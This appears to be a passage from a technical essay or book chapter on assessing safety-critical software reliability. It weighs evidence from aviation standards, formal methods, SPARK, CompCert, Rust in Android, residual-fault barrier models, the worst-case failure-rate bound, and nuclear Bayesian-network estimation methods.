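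The council still saw a role for process, because someone has to show that the program in service is the one that the engineers tested and analysed. It also accepted that meeting its demands would sometimes cost too much. Some systems would have to be simpler, and others might be impossible to build with existing technology.

An argument about the product is better evidence than a record of compliance because it concerns the program being assessed. But even with an excellent argument, an assessor still has to judge whether it justifies confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

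### Proposals to test the standards

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway suggest finding out whether safety standards work. They treat current practice as an experiment in which developers build software to a standard, regulators accept it, and everyone learns later whether it was safe. The experiment is unplanned because hardly anyone collects the data that would show whether the standard made a difference. Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 to work out how to do better.

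The participants first had to decide what it means for a standard to work. A standard might reduce uncertainty about how the software will behave, prevent particular mistakes that have caused accidents before, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard.

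If only good teams can meet a strict standard, software built to it could have a good record even if the required techniques did nothing. A regulator could still use compliance as a sign of quality, but it would become less reliable if weaker teams learned to produce the same paperwork.

One proposal was to compare bug, incident and accident reports for software developed to different levels, to see whether stricter levels go with fewer dangerous faults. Researchers could also run experiments on single techniques, for example by planting defects in a program and counting how many the reviewers find. Experiments can establish cause, which historical comparisons usually can't, but volunteers have little time and students may not be representative of professionals. A technique's value may depend on which others a team uses with it, so adding up results for single techniques could mislead.

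Graydon and Holloway expected access to data to be the main obstacle to historical studies. Companies worry that competitors will copy them or that someone will use the records in a lawsuit. The two researchers suggested using a trusted broker to collect and anonymise the data, and asked companies to let engineers volunteer for experiments, just as professionals donate time to review papers. Some researchers are comparing the error rates of different methods directly, without waiting for the standards to be tested.

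### The service record of aircraft software

The best reply to the critics is that aircraft software has an excellent record. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022, after nearly 30 years of service since DO-178B, when there were about 27,000 commercial jets in use. They knew of no accident in passenger service in which an aircraft was destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. They concluded that meeting the standards' objectives had been sufficient, and that things had turned out better than Littlewood and Strigini feared in 1993.

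If each of those jets flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would log about 810 million hours in ten years. If no such accident happened in that time, the formula for failure-free operation would give 99% confidence that the accident rate is below about six per billion flight hours. That bound is within a factor of ten of the aviation target and far lower than anyone could have shown before the aircraft entered service.

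But this is an average over many programs, and it counts only destroyed aircraft. Pilots and backup systems may have kept many software failures from causing crashes, much as the interlocks on the Therac-20 hid its fault. A program used on a small fleet could also be far worse than average without having caused an accident yet.

The claim also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, as at Warsaw in 1993. In São Paulo in 2007, an Airbus A320 overran the runway after the pilot put only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. He knew the other engine's reverser was out of order, but the requirements allowed neither reverser to deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

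Daniels and Tudor see requirements as the main weakness and would direct more effort there. This is a fair defence of DO-178C, whose objectives assume that a separate safety analysis has produced sound requirements for the system. It is less reassuring for passengers, because any estimate of how likely software is to contribute to a crash has to include accidents involving faulty requirements. With those included, the record looks good but not perfect.

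It is also hard to say how much of the record is due to the standard. Graydon and Holloway point out that careful developers might be the cause of both compliance and safe operation. Nobody has properly measured even the correlation between the two, which would be difficult because the standards have changed and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or autonomous software.

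The record provides even less evidence about any single activity, because developers working to the same level do mostly the same things. At level A, for example, they must run tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These tests are expensive, experts disagree about how much they help, and there is little public data. If every level A program goes through them, the accident record includes no level A programs built without them to compare against. A regulator who wants to drop the tests, or let developers replace them with a cheaper analysis, can't tell from 30 years of safe flying whether that would make aircraft more dangerous.

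## Measured error rates of different development methods

To find out whether a technique is worth its cost, someone has to count the errors in programs built with and without it. In 1996, Strigini and Fenton called the data on how methods affect reliability scarce and inconclusive. They knew of no evidence that firms with higher process maturity ratings delivered more reliable products. The data have improved since then, and a few comparisons now show very large effects, though most of these are on a single kind of fault.

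### Formal methods in an air traffic system

In the early 1990s, the British firm Praxis built CDIS, an information display system for the Civil Aviation Authority's air traffic controllers, in about 200,000 lines of C. Praxis used formal methods, in which engineers write specifications or designs in mathematical notation and can sometimes prove things about them. It specified the core of the system formally but designed only part of the code formally. It used VDM, a notation for data and the operations on it, for the application modules. It combined VDM with CCS, which describes processes that run at the same time, for the network software, and used finite state machines for other processes. It designed the user interface informally.

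In *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) used this mixture to compare modules that shared a developer, a customer and a schedule. They traced about 3,000 fault reports from before delivery in June 1992 to the modules that engineers changed as a result, then counted changes for another two years. The rates below come from their figures, as reported in Finney's (1998) *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*.

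| Design | Changes per 1,000 lines before delivery | Faults per module in unit tests | Changes per 1,000 lines after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite state machines | 13.6 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| VDM | 25.2 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| VDM with CCS | 9.1 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| All formal | 19.6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Informal | 21.0 | 0.70 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, engineers changed formally and informally designed code at almost the same rate. After delivery, the informally designed code needed nearly three times as many changes per line. This difference is too large to be due to chance. Engineers made 185 changes after delivery, and about 105 of them would have been in the formally designed code if the design method had made no difference, but only 59 were.

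Testing may have removed more of the faults from the formal modules, which would reconcile the two results. About 3% of recorded changes to the formal code came after delivery, compared with 7% for the informal code. Pfleeger and Hatton also found that both the formal and informal modules were unusually simple and loosely connected, which makes code easier to test. Because both groups were simple, simplicity can't explain the difference between them. If the simplicity came from the formal specification, as Pfleeger and Hatton suspected, both groups benefited and the comparison doesn't measure any of that benefit.

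The main rival explanation is that the formal and informal modules had different functions and were written by different people. Praxis used formal design mainly in the critical modules, which it gave to its best developers. The informal code included the user interface, where faults are easy to notice. In unit testing, the testers ran the VDM/CCS code end to end but put the informal code in a test harness. The figure of 0.13 faults per module may therefore reflect the testing as much as the design. Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, adds that the "fault reports" were reports of failures, and that the researchers did little to trace their root causes.

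Finney also compared the 0.58 with rates from other published projects, which ranged from 1.4 to 30 faults per thousand lines. That comparison is weaker because 0.58 covers only the less fault-prone part of one system, while the other figures cover whole products. The rate for all the CDIS code in the table was about 1.0. Hatton (2000) showed in a set of slides that fault density depends on how people count lines in C and how long they have been counting faults, and both are likely to vary between firms.

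*Comments on Formal Methods Application*, a published response to a later experiment, calls the CDIS results inconclusive. The formally designed modules did need fewer changes in service, but the results do seem inconclusive about the cause, because nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the notation and how much to the programmers.

### Languages and certification levels in avionics

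Andy German led a group at the British defence company QinetiQ that advised the Ministry of Defence on certifying large military aircraft. In 2003, he published results from static analysis, which examines code without running it. The programs analysed ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, flight surfaces and anti-skid brakes. He counted "anomalies" in the code, only about 1% of which had safety implications.

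| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 | 50 |
| PL/M | 20 | – | – |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | 12.5 | – | – |
| SPARK | 4 | – | – |

SPARK is a restricted version of Ada, designed so that tools can check programs thoroughly. SPARK code had about a sixth as many anomalies as ordinary Ada and far fewer than C. German concluded that SPARK was the most reliable choice for safety-critical software and that developers should avoid C.

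SPARK had an advantage in this comparison, however, because its developers normally run static analysis while they write, so they have already removed many of the problems that a later static analysis would find. German also mentions about 220 suggested rules for C and 80 for Ada, so if analysts count broken rules, C code has more that it can break. Automatically generated code had the best results for both C and Ada, and generated C did better than average Ada, so how people produce the code may matter as much as the language.

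German also compared anomaly rates at aviation's level A, which requires expensive tests of individual conditions, and level B, which does not. He found no significant difference, and took this as evidence that static analysis finds anomalies that even very thorough testing misses.

German's result is good evidence only that the extra level A tests do little about the anomalies he counted. The tests may still remove faults that static analysis can't detect, in which case level A code would be better in a way that his count could not measure.

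These figures also can't be compared with those for CDIS. Analysts found SPARK's four anomalies per thousand lines by searching for them, whereas engineers made the 0.58 changes per thousand lines of formally designed CDIS code mostly because something had gone wrong. The roughly sevenfold difference therefore doesn't show that the SPARK code was worse. Ladkin (2017), in *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble*, quotes about 23 errors per thousand lines, 1.4 of them safety-critical, for the software of the C-130J military transport aircraft. He also cites a view that one error per thousand lines is "world-class" in some areas of safety-critical software. A buyer would need to know what kind of error each rate covers before preferring one supplier to another.

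### Programs with a mathematical proof

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. Most compilers contain bugs that occasionally make them produce the wrong instructions. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers wrote a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the program's meaning.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

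CompCert also produced wrong translations at first, but they came from parts that the proof did not cover. Another problem came from the description of the processor on which the proof relied. It set no limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for the real processor. After the developers fixed the errors, the researchers tested a development version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong translations. CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they found no errors in the optimising stages.

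CompCert performs fewer optimisations than the big commercial and open-source compilers, so it has fewer places to go wrong. Csmith also left out some features of C at the time, including floating-point arithmetic. But CompCert's simplicity is a poor explanation for the whole result, because the researchers searched very hard for errors in the proven parts and found none, as the proof would lead one to expect.

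*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for bugs that proofs had not ruled out. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network and have to stay consistent when messages arrive late or machines crash. The researchers reviewed and tested three research systems with proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results.

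Of the 16 errors the researchers found, 11 were in the code that connects the proven program to the network and the operating system, 3 were in the specifications, and 2 were in the verification tools. A tool could, for example, accept a program as proven after the prover had crashed. The researchers found no errors in the protocols, which are known to be hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs.

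Sixteen bugs in three systems do not give an error rate comparable with that of ordinary software, because the researchers did not search matched systems without proofs equally hard. The three systems were also research prototypes, which have had fewer users to find and report problems. The results are more useful for showing where faults remain. A developer with a good proof should probably test the connecting code and check the specification next.

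### Memory safety in Android

The largest measured effect comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory they should not touch, and attackers use such errors to take over devices. The Rust language's compiler rejects most of these errors, but it does not check some operations in blocks that the programmer marks as "unsafe".

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) counts memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are memory errors that an attacker might exploit. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. Google (2025) calls this a thousandfold reduction, which is cautious because the raw rates differ by a factor of 5,000.

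One vulnerability is very little data. If vulnerabilities occur independently, finding only one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number as high as 4.7. Even that would be just under one per million lines, about a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++. The flaw was a buffer overflow, where a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw never reached a public release and that another safeguard, in Android's memory allocator, had made it impossible to exploit.

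The age of the code is the most serious rival explanation. People have had decades to find flaws in some of the C and C++ code and only a few years with the Rust code. They may also search C and C++ harder because they expect to find more flaws there. But these effects could explain the whole difference only if people were missing about 999 of every 1,000 Rust flaws that they would have found in C or C++. That is very hard to believe, because the Rust compiler is known to reject such errors.

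*Rust in Android* also reports that developers had to roll back, or undo, Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Any kind of serious problem can lead to a rollback, so this suggests that Rust helps with more than memory. But a fourfold difference is small enough that other factors could explain much of it. The developers who chose Rust may be unusually careful, or may be working on easier parts of the system.

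### One class of fault and the total

A thousandfold reduction in memory-safety vulnerabilities does not make a program a thousand times safer. Suppose a class of fault makes up a share s of the total, and a new method divides that class by k while leaving everything else alone. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is:

1 − s(1 − 1/k)

A thousandfold reduction in one class of fault removes about 75% of all faults if that class made up three quarters of the total, but only about 20% if it made up one fifth. Vander Stoep reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Perfect memory safety from then on would still leave more than four fifths of the vulnerabilities, such as missing permission checks.

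A falling share can also mislead. If a system has 60 memory-safety flaws and 40 others, the share is 60%. If the others grow to 240, the share drops to 20%, although nobody has removed any memory-safety flaws. The density figures avoid this problem, so they are better evidence for Rust than the share is.

Sometimes a method replaces one kind of failure with another. If a C program writes to an array position that doesn't exist, it may overwrite other data and keep running, while a Rust program normally stops. On a phone this is a clear improvement, because a crash is much better than letting an intruder in. In a flight computer, stopping at the wrong moment could be the more dangerous failure.

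### Other reasons for a low count

Suppose that easy modules have one fault per thousand lines and hard ones have four, whichever method is used. A firm tries a new method mainly on easy work, so that 80% of the new code is easy, while 80% of the old code is hard. The new code will average 1.6 faults per thousand lines and the old code 3.4. The new method will appear to halve the fault rate even though it has no effect. The opposite bias may have occurred at CDIS, where the formally designed modules were the critical ones. If they were also harder, the comparison understates the benefit of formal design.

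Stronger teams cause the same problem. Praxis has sometimes charged 50% more than the standard daily rate, so its customers probably care a lot about quality and can pay for it. They may also write clearer requirements. Hall's *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* compares a single Praxis project with average defect densities for firms at each level of process maturity. Those averages include ordinary teams on ordinary jobs, while a single project can look good because its team was excellent or because someone chose it after seeing the result.

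Fault counts also depend on how hard people look. If two programs have 100 faults each, and testers find and fix 80 in one and 40 in the other, the first enters service with 20 faults and the second with 60. A manager comparing the test reports would still think the first program was worse. British nuclear inspectors have a reasonable rule that many faults in an independent check suggest a poor development method, but they might also suggest an unusually good check.

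Researchers can estimate what share of a system's faults reviewers find by planting known faults in it. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted faults and 30 real ones, they have probably found about 60% of the real ones as well, which would mean about 50 real faults in all. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and real faults have usually survived because they are hard to find.

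A program's age also affects its fault count. The total number of known faults can only rise, but people usually find new ones less often as the easy ones are fixed. A fair comparison counts faults over the same period after release, such as the first two years, and adjusts for how much the program was used. Comparing new Rust code with all of Android's accumulated C and C++ does neither, but the difference there is large enough that it would remain after both corrections.

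### What a convincing comparison needs

In the best study design, researchers would give many teams the same specification, assign each team a development method at random, and run the same tests on every finished program. The tests should match real use, and someone with no stake in the outcome should judge the results. Researchers should also decide what to count before they see the data, because almost any method looks good on some measure.

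In *Cleanroom Software Development*, Selby, Basili and Baker (1985) had 15 three-person teams write the same system, in versions of 800 to 2,300 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom, a method in which programmers specify and read code carefully but leave running it to separate testers. The other five worked conventionally. The Cleanroom programs passed a higher proportion of tests based on expected use. It is hard to know whether this would hold for a program a hundred times larger, where much of the difficulty is getting the parts to work together.

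Finney describes a British Aerospace trial that was more realistic but had fewer teams. Two separate teams built a "trusted gateway", a device that stops classified messages from reaching the wrong network. Both followed the company's usual process, but one added formal specification. Its engineer asked the customer about 60 questions on the requirements, compared with about 40 from the other team's engineer, and found an exceptional case that the other engineer missed. The omission caused serious trouble later. But each team had only one engineer at that stage, so the differences may have come from the engineers rather than the notation. In the next stage, the two engineers had different levels of experience.

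Better trials are rare because they need too many teams. Suppose teams that use the same method typically differ from their average by a factor of two in fault density. To have an 80% chance of detecting a method that halves the density, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 16 teams for each method. Comparing two methods would therefore take about 32 versions of the same system, and nobody would pay for that many versions of an air traffic system. Researchers could instead use records of existing projects, if firms were willing to share them. However, *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, points out that investigators find it difficult to detect software failures in accidents.

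Of the five studies of real systems, those of CompCert and Android come closest to showing that a method caused an improvement. Csmith tested every compiler in the same way, and the errors were absent exactly where the proof applied. The Android comparison was less even, but the effect is very large and has a well-understood explanation. The CDIS study had the advantage of comparing code within one project, but its effect was less than threefold, and the choice of developers could explain it. German's figures for languages are harder to interpret because SPARK's developers use the same kind of analysis that produced the figures. Fonseca and colleagues did not search any comparison group the way they searched the systems they studied.

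The evidence is therefore strongest for claims about particular classes of fault. A developer who moves from C++ to Rust can expect far fewer memory errors, and one who proves a compiler's optimiser correct can expect far fewer wrong translations from it. Neither developer can infer from this how often the finished product will fail. An American experiment tried to measure that by having two teams each build the same system, one with formal methods and the other with a mature conventional process. An independent group then ran extensive statistical tests on both programs, and neither team had met the customer's reliability target within the budget and schedule.

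## From a development method to remaining faults to a failure rate

Comparing methods can show which one leaves fewer faults of a certain kind, but a regulator needs to know how often the finished system will fail. To estimate this, some engineers first estimate the number of remaining faults (those still in the system when it enters service), then convert that number to a failure rate or a probability of failure on demand (pfd). The approach is appealing because developers often have plenty of records of mistakes they caught, even if their finished systems have hardly ever failed.

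### Counting the faults that escape

In a barrier model, each stage of development adds faults, and each review or test is a barrier that catches a fraction of the faults that reach it. Faults that get past the last barrier remain in the system. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, describe how to build such a model from a company's records. The assessor has to find out how many faults each stage adds and what fraction each barrier catches. These fractions depend on the type of fault, because module testing is good at finding coding mistakes but poor at finding wrong requirements.

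If a project adds R faults of one type, and successive barriers catch fractions D₁, D₂ and so on of those that reach them, the number that escape is:

R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × …

Adding up the escapes for all types gives N, the number of remaining faults.

Suppose a small project has three stages. Writing the requirements adds 20 faults, and a review catches half of them. Design adds another 20, and the design review catches 60% of these and 20% of the remaining requirements faults. Coding adds 40. Testing then catches 95% of the coding faults, 75% of the remaining design faults and 25% of the remaining requirements faults.

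| Type of fault | Added | Left after requirements review | Left after design review | Left after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 20 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Design | 20 | – | 8 | 2 |
| Coding | 40 | – | – | 2 |
| Total left | – | 10 | 16 | 10 |

The engineers have found 70 of the 80 faults, and 10 remain. Requirements faults are a quarter of the faults added but more than half of those remaining, because the later barriers rarely catch them. Bloomfield and Guerra predicted the same pattern at the company they studied, where the barriers were about ten times less effective against requirements faults than against design and coding faults.

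The number of faults found is a poor guide to the number left. If every barrier in the example were a tenth less effective, so that the requirements review caught 45% instead of 50%, the engineers would find 64 faults instead of 70. A manager might not notice the difference, but about 16 faults would remain instead of 10.

### A trial on two projects

Bloomfield and Guerra applied the model to two projects at a company that makes safety-critical systems. For a program of about 1,500 lines, they went through the quality records by hand to work out where each fault came from and what caught it. Most of the recorded changes were improvements to documents or responses to new customer requirements, rather than fault corrections.

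The project's barriers were weaker than published figures would suggest. Its design and code reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults that reached them, compared with 40% to 90% in the published figures. Its tests caught at most 37% to 48%, compared with 60% to 90% elsewhere. The project's figures are upper limits because nobody could count the faults that every barrier had missed. An assessor who used typical industry figures would have been too optimistic about this project, though Bloomfield and Guerra found that using them instead of the project's own figures changed the predicted number of remaining faults by no more than a factor of two or three.

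Bloomfield and Guerra then used the model to predict the remaining faults in the company's other project, which had about 2,500 new lines of code. The model gave a 50% chance of between 2 and 7 faults, and users found 5. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it is a single result and many cruder models would also have predicted a handful of faults. The model did worse on the faults found during development. It gave a 90% chance of between 0.91 and 7.87 per 100 lines, and the company had recorded 0.48. Its accurate prediction of the remaining faults may therefore have been partly luck.

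Barrier models can also underestimate the remaining faults if the projects with more faults added also let a larger share escape. Suppose half of a firm's projects are easy, with 40 faults added to each and 5% escaping, and half are hard, with 120 added and 20% escaping. An assessor who multiplies the average number added, 80, by the average escape rate, 12.5%, will predict 10 remaining faults per project. The true average is 13, and the hard projects have 24 each. Bloomfield and Guerra warn that an unfamiliar problem or a stressful schedule could lead developers both to make more mistakes and to review each other's work less carefully.

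Much of a barrier model comes from data, at least for a company that keeps good records. People use judgement to classify the faults, choose how widely each rate might vary, and decide that the next project will be like the last ones. For companies without records, Bloomfield and Guerra thought generic figures would still be useful for rejecting the more outlandish claims.

### The worst-case bound

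An assessor who knows that ten faults remain still does not know how often they will cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives an upper limit on the failure rate that requires no knowledge of the individual faults.

Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after T hours is e^(−λT), so on average its contribution to the failure rate at that point is:

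λe^(−λT)

After 10,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours is almost certainly gone, and its average contribution to the failure rate is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A fault that causes a failure every million hours is almost certainly still there, but it contributes only 10⁻⁶ per hour. The worst faults are in between, frequent enough to matter but rare enough to have a good chance of surviving.

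To find the worst rate, set the derivative with respect to λ, which is e^(−λT)(1 − λT), equal to zero. This gives λ = 1/T. Putting that back into the formula gives a maximum contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so N faults together can contribute at most:

N/(eT)

If the ten faults from the earlier example remain in a program that has run for 10,000 hours, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 3.7 failures in 10,000 hours (one every 2,700 hours). Halving the number of faults halves the bound, and so does doubling the hours. The same reasoning applies to systems that act only on demand, where T is the number of demands and the bound is a pfd.

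Bishop and Bloomfield made four main assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures.
- The operational profile stays the same.
- Engineers notice every failure and correct the fault immediately.
- No two faults cause failures on the same inputs. (If some do, adding up their contributions only makes the bound more cautious.)

They argued that breaking these assumptions often does little harm in the long run. If engineers introduce a new fault while fixing an old one, the new fault will also either cause a failure or prove to be rare. If users switch to a part of the program that nobody has used before, the failure rate may jump, but the bound should hold again after the program has run for long enough in all its modes. Poor diagnosis has a lasting effect, because if a fault has to cause three failures before anyone fixes it, the bound is three times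 higher.

The estimate of N matters most. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that the bound is invalid if engineers later find more faults than the assessor estimated.

### What the bound can support

The bound applies to the average failure rate over many programs, so a single program can exceed it. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) points out that a fault with the worst possible rate has a 37% chance of surviving. If it survives, the program's failure rate is 1/T, which is 2.7 times the bound. If a program had ten faults, all with this rate, it would have roughly an even chance of exceeding the bound and about a 3% chance of having a failure rate nearly twice the bound. An assessor who needs 99% confidence therefore has to add a margin to the bound.

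For most programs, however, the bound is too pessimistic, because their faults have very different failure rates and only a few can be near the worst rate at any time. If the ten faults' rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the faults would cause about 0.9 failures in 10,000 hours instead of 3.7. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic bound from evidence that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve.

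Bishop and Bloomfield compared the original bound with failure data from an experiment, two other software systems and a telephone switching system. The bound held up fairly well. The switches sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than it required. One of the other systems occasionally failed more often than the bound allowed, perhaps because its use had changed. But Bishop and Bloomfield set N to the number of faults eventually found in each system, or to about one and a half times that number. The comparison therefore supports the conversion from faults to a failure rate, but it doesn't show that anyone could have estimated N beforehand.

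Even with the bound, the strictest targets remain difficult to test for. To bring the bound down to an average of one failure in a billion hours, a system with ten remaining faults would need 3.7 billion hours of use, and one with a single remaining fault would still need 370 million.

Much stronger claims are possible if the average number of faults is well below one. If one program in ten has a single fault and the others have none, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that a program that has run for T hours without failing has at least a 97.5% chance of running for another T without failing. For another 100T, the chance is still about 90%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which uses only the failure-free running time, gives 50% and 1% for the same two periods. In the three-stage example, however, reducing ten faults to 0.1 would mean catching 99.9% of the 80 faults instead of 87.5%. It is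 hard to see how a barrier model could be accurate enough to justify such a claim. A single failure would also refute the claim, because it would show that the program had at least one fault.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The worst-case bound is very pessimistic about such faults. After 10,000 hours of use, it allows each fault up to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, about 1,600 times the rate of a 5,000-year fault. Two programs with ten faults each therefore have the same bound even if one is hundreds of times more reliable. An assessor could use the bound to reassure a regulator, but not to decide which of two programs with similar fault counts is better.

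Adams's data also suggest that programs may contain far more remaining faults than their developers think, because developers calibrate their models with known faults. Bloomfield and Guerra call this the iceberg effect. They thought it unlikely at the company they studied, because its products were small and had been in use for many years. It would probably have little effect on the bound anyway, because faults rare enough to stay hidden add very little to the failure rate. It would take well over a thousand hidden 5,000-year faults to add as much as the bound allows for one ordinary fault. The effect is more serious for a claim that a program is fault-free.

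### The NRC's Bayesian network

The bound is also useless for a system that has not run yet, because N/(eT) is infinite when T is zero. Nuclear regulators often have to judge a protection system before it has run. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate a pfd from the quality of the development work. Their report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, is better known as NUREG/CR-7233.

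A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities pointing to it. When someone observes one quantity, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the others. The network in NUREG/CR-7233 is essentially a barrier model with five stages, from requirements to installation, in which the fault rates depend on how well people did the work.

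At each stage, the network has two variables, development quality and checking quality, which can each be high, medium or low. Nobody can observe these directly, so an expert who knows the project scores a list of activities, such as hazard analysis and test planning. An activity scores medium if the team did everything the standards require, high if the team did extra work that should significantly improve the software, and low if some of the required work was unsatisfactory.

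Chu and colleagues measure the program's size in function points, which reflect how much it does and how complex it is. The quality of development determines how many faults the team adds per function point. The quality of checking and the program's size determine the chance of catching each new fault and each fault left over from earlier stages. A computer simulates the five stages many times with different random draws to get a probability distribution for the number of remaining faults.

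Nearly all the numbers in the tables began as expert opinion. Thirteen experts commented on the structure of the network, and experts from seven organisations then supplied the probabilities. Some of these experts disagreed widely. *Bayesian Belief Network Model Quantification Using Distribution-Based Node Probability* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of catching new requirements faults in a simple program with medium-quality checking. One expert's best estimate was 68% (range 47% to 89%), and another's was 87% (range 82% to 92%). The researchers kept both opinions by combining them into one broader distribution.

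They then updated the tables with data from a handbook on American software projects. The handbook did not give the number of projects behind its figures, so they counted each figure as a single observation. They classed the handbook's projects as high, medium or low quality mostly by process maturity ratings. This is a shaky basis, because Strigini and Fenton had found little evidence that such ratings are associated with reliable products.

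Even so, after Lee and colleagues added the handbook data and the fault reports from the two trial systems, the average number of faults added per function point in the coding stage fell by 48%, and its standard deviation fell by 77%. The experts' opinions were evidently so uncertain that a few observations could outweigh them.

### The trial on a reactor protection system

One of the trial systems was IDiPS-RPS, a prototype from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute meant to shut down a reactor in an emergency. It had 56 function points, and a single expert scored its development. Lee and colleagues estimated that 9.89 faults remained, with a standard deviation of 13.19, so the true number could plausibly be as low as one or as high as thirty. When they left out the two most unusual expert opinions on each question, the estimate fell to 7.53 and the standard deviation to 7.92.

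The prototype had not yet been installed in a plant, so there were no failures in service to compare with the estimate. The researchers had also used the prototype's fault reports to update the tables. This is a legitimate way to improve an estimate, but it means the trial was not an independent test of the network.

To convert faults to a pfd, Chu and colleagues assumed that the two are proportional. They took the average pfd of similar systems in service and divided it by the number of faults in typical nuclear safety software, which gives a pfd per fault. The calculation for a new system is then:

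pfd = average pfd of similar systems × (faults in this system / faults in a typical system)

Suppose typical software had ten remaining faults and a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate of 9.89 faults in IDiPS-RPS would give almost the same pfd, and the lower estimate of 7.53 would give 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The experts' disagreement would therefore change the pfd by only about a quarter.

The assumption of proportionality could cause a much larger error, because Adams's data suggest that some faults cause failures far more often than others. Chu and colleagues made the assumption for simplicity and to demonstrate the method. They warned that using their results "to support regulatory decision-making is inappropriate", which seems right.

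### Human error rates in BAHAMAS

In *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software* (2021), Shorthill, Bao and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh present BAHAMAS, a method designed to need even less information about the software. It uses human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how often people make mistakes in particular tasks. Since software faults come from human mistakes, BAHAMAS uses these estimates to calculate the probability that a program contains any fault.

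They tried the method on a processor that should send a signal when a reactor needs to shut down. They used an established technique for predicting human error to estimate that people developing typical safety software make a mistake with probability 3.04 × 10⁻⁴ in a requirements task and 2.28 × 10⁻³ in a programming task. A small Bayesian network combined these probabilities for the different parts of the processor and gave a 1.285% chance of at least one fault. The chance was 1.179% with slightly better figures for this processor.

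They also needed a pfd for typical safety software. They chose a prior that peaks at 10⁻⁴, the highest pfd allowed at SIL 4, and updated it with 4,457 demands on real protection systems, none of which had failed. The demands came from NUREG/CR-7233. The average pfd fell from 1.3 × 10⁻² to 2.04 × 10⁻⁴. Scaling this by the ratio of the two fault probabilities gives the result for the processor:

2.04 × 10⁻⁴ × (1.179 / 1.285) = 1.87 × 10⁻⁴

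Almost all of this answer comes from the 4,457 demands. An assessor who knew only about these demands and gave every possible pfd equal weight would put the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 in 4,459, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The analysis of human error lowered the typical figure by only 8%. That reduction is mainly illustrative, because the researchers had no public information about how the processor's software was written and assumed it was developed like typical systems.

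The data therefore support the result better than it first appears, but they come from other systems. If all the systems are equally reliable, 4,457 demands support a pfd of about 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, by the formula for failure-free tests. We cannot tell from these data whether this processor is more or less reliable than average.

Shorthill and colleagues also assumed that only 5% of failures would disable all the identical processors at once, which gave a probability of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ for losing them together. The 5% comes from a figure for safety systems built with good engineering practices. That figure looks optimistic for software, because identical copies of a program tend to fail together. If every failure affected all the copies, the probability would be 20 times higher.

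### Checking the estimates

The two nuclear methods give fault estimates that differ by a factor of about 800. IDiPS-RPS had an estimated ten faults, while the processor in the BAHAMAS study had about a 1% chance of having any. Part of the gap is due to scope, since the first figure covers a complete protection system and the second a single processor, but scope is unlikely to explain all of it.

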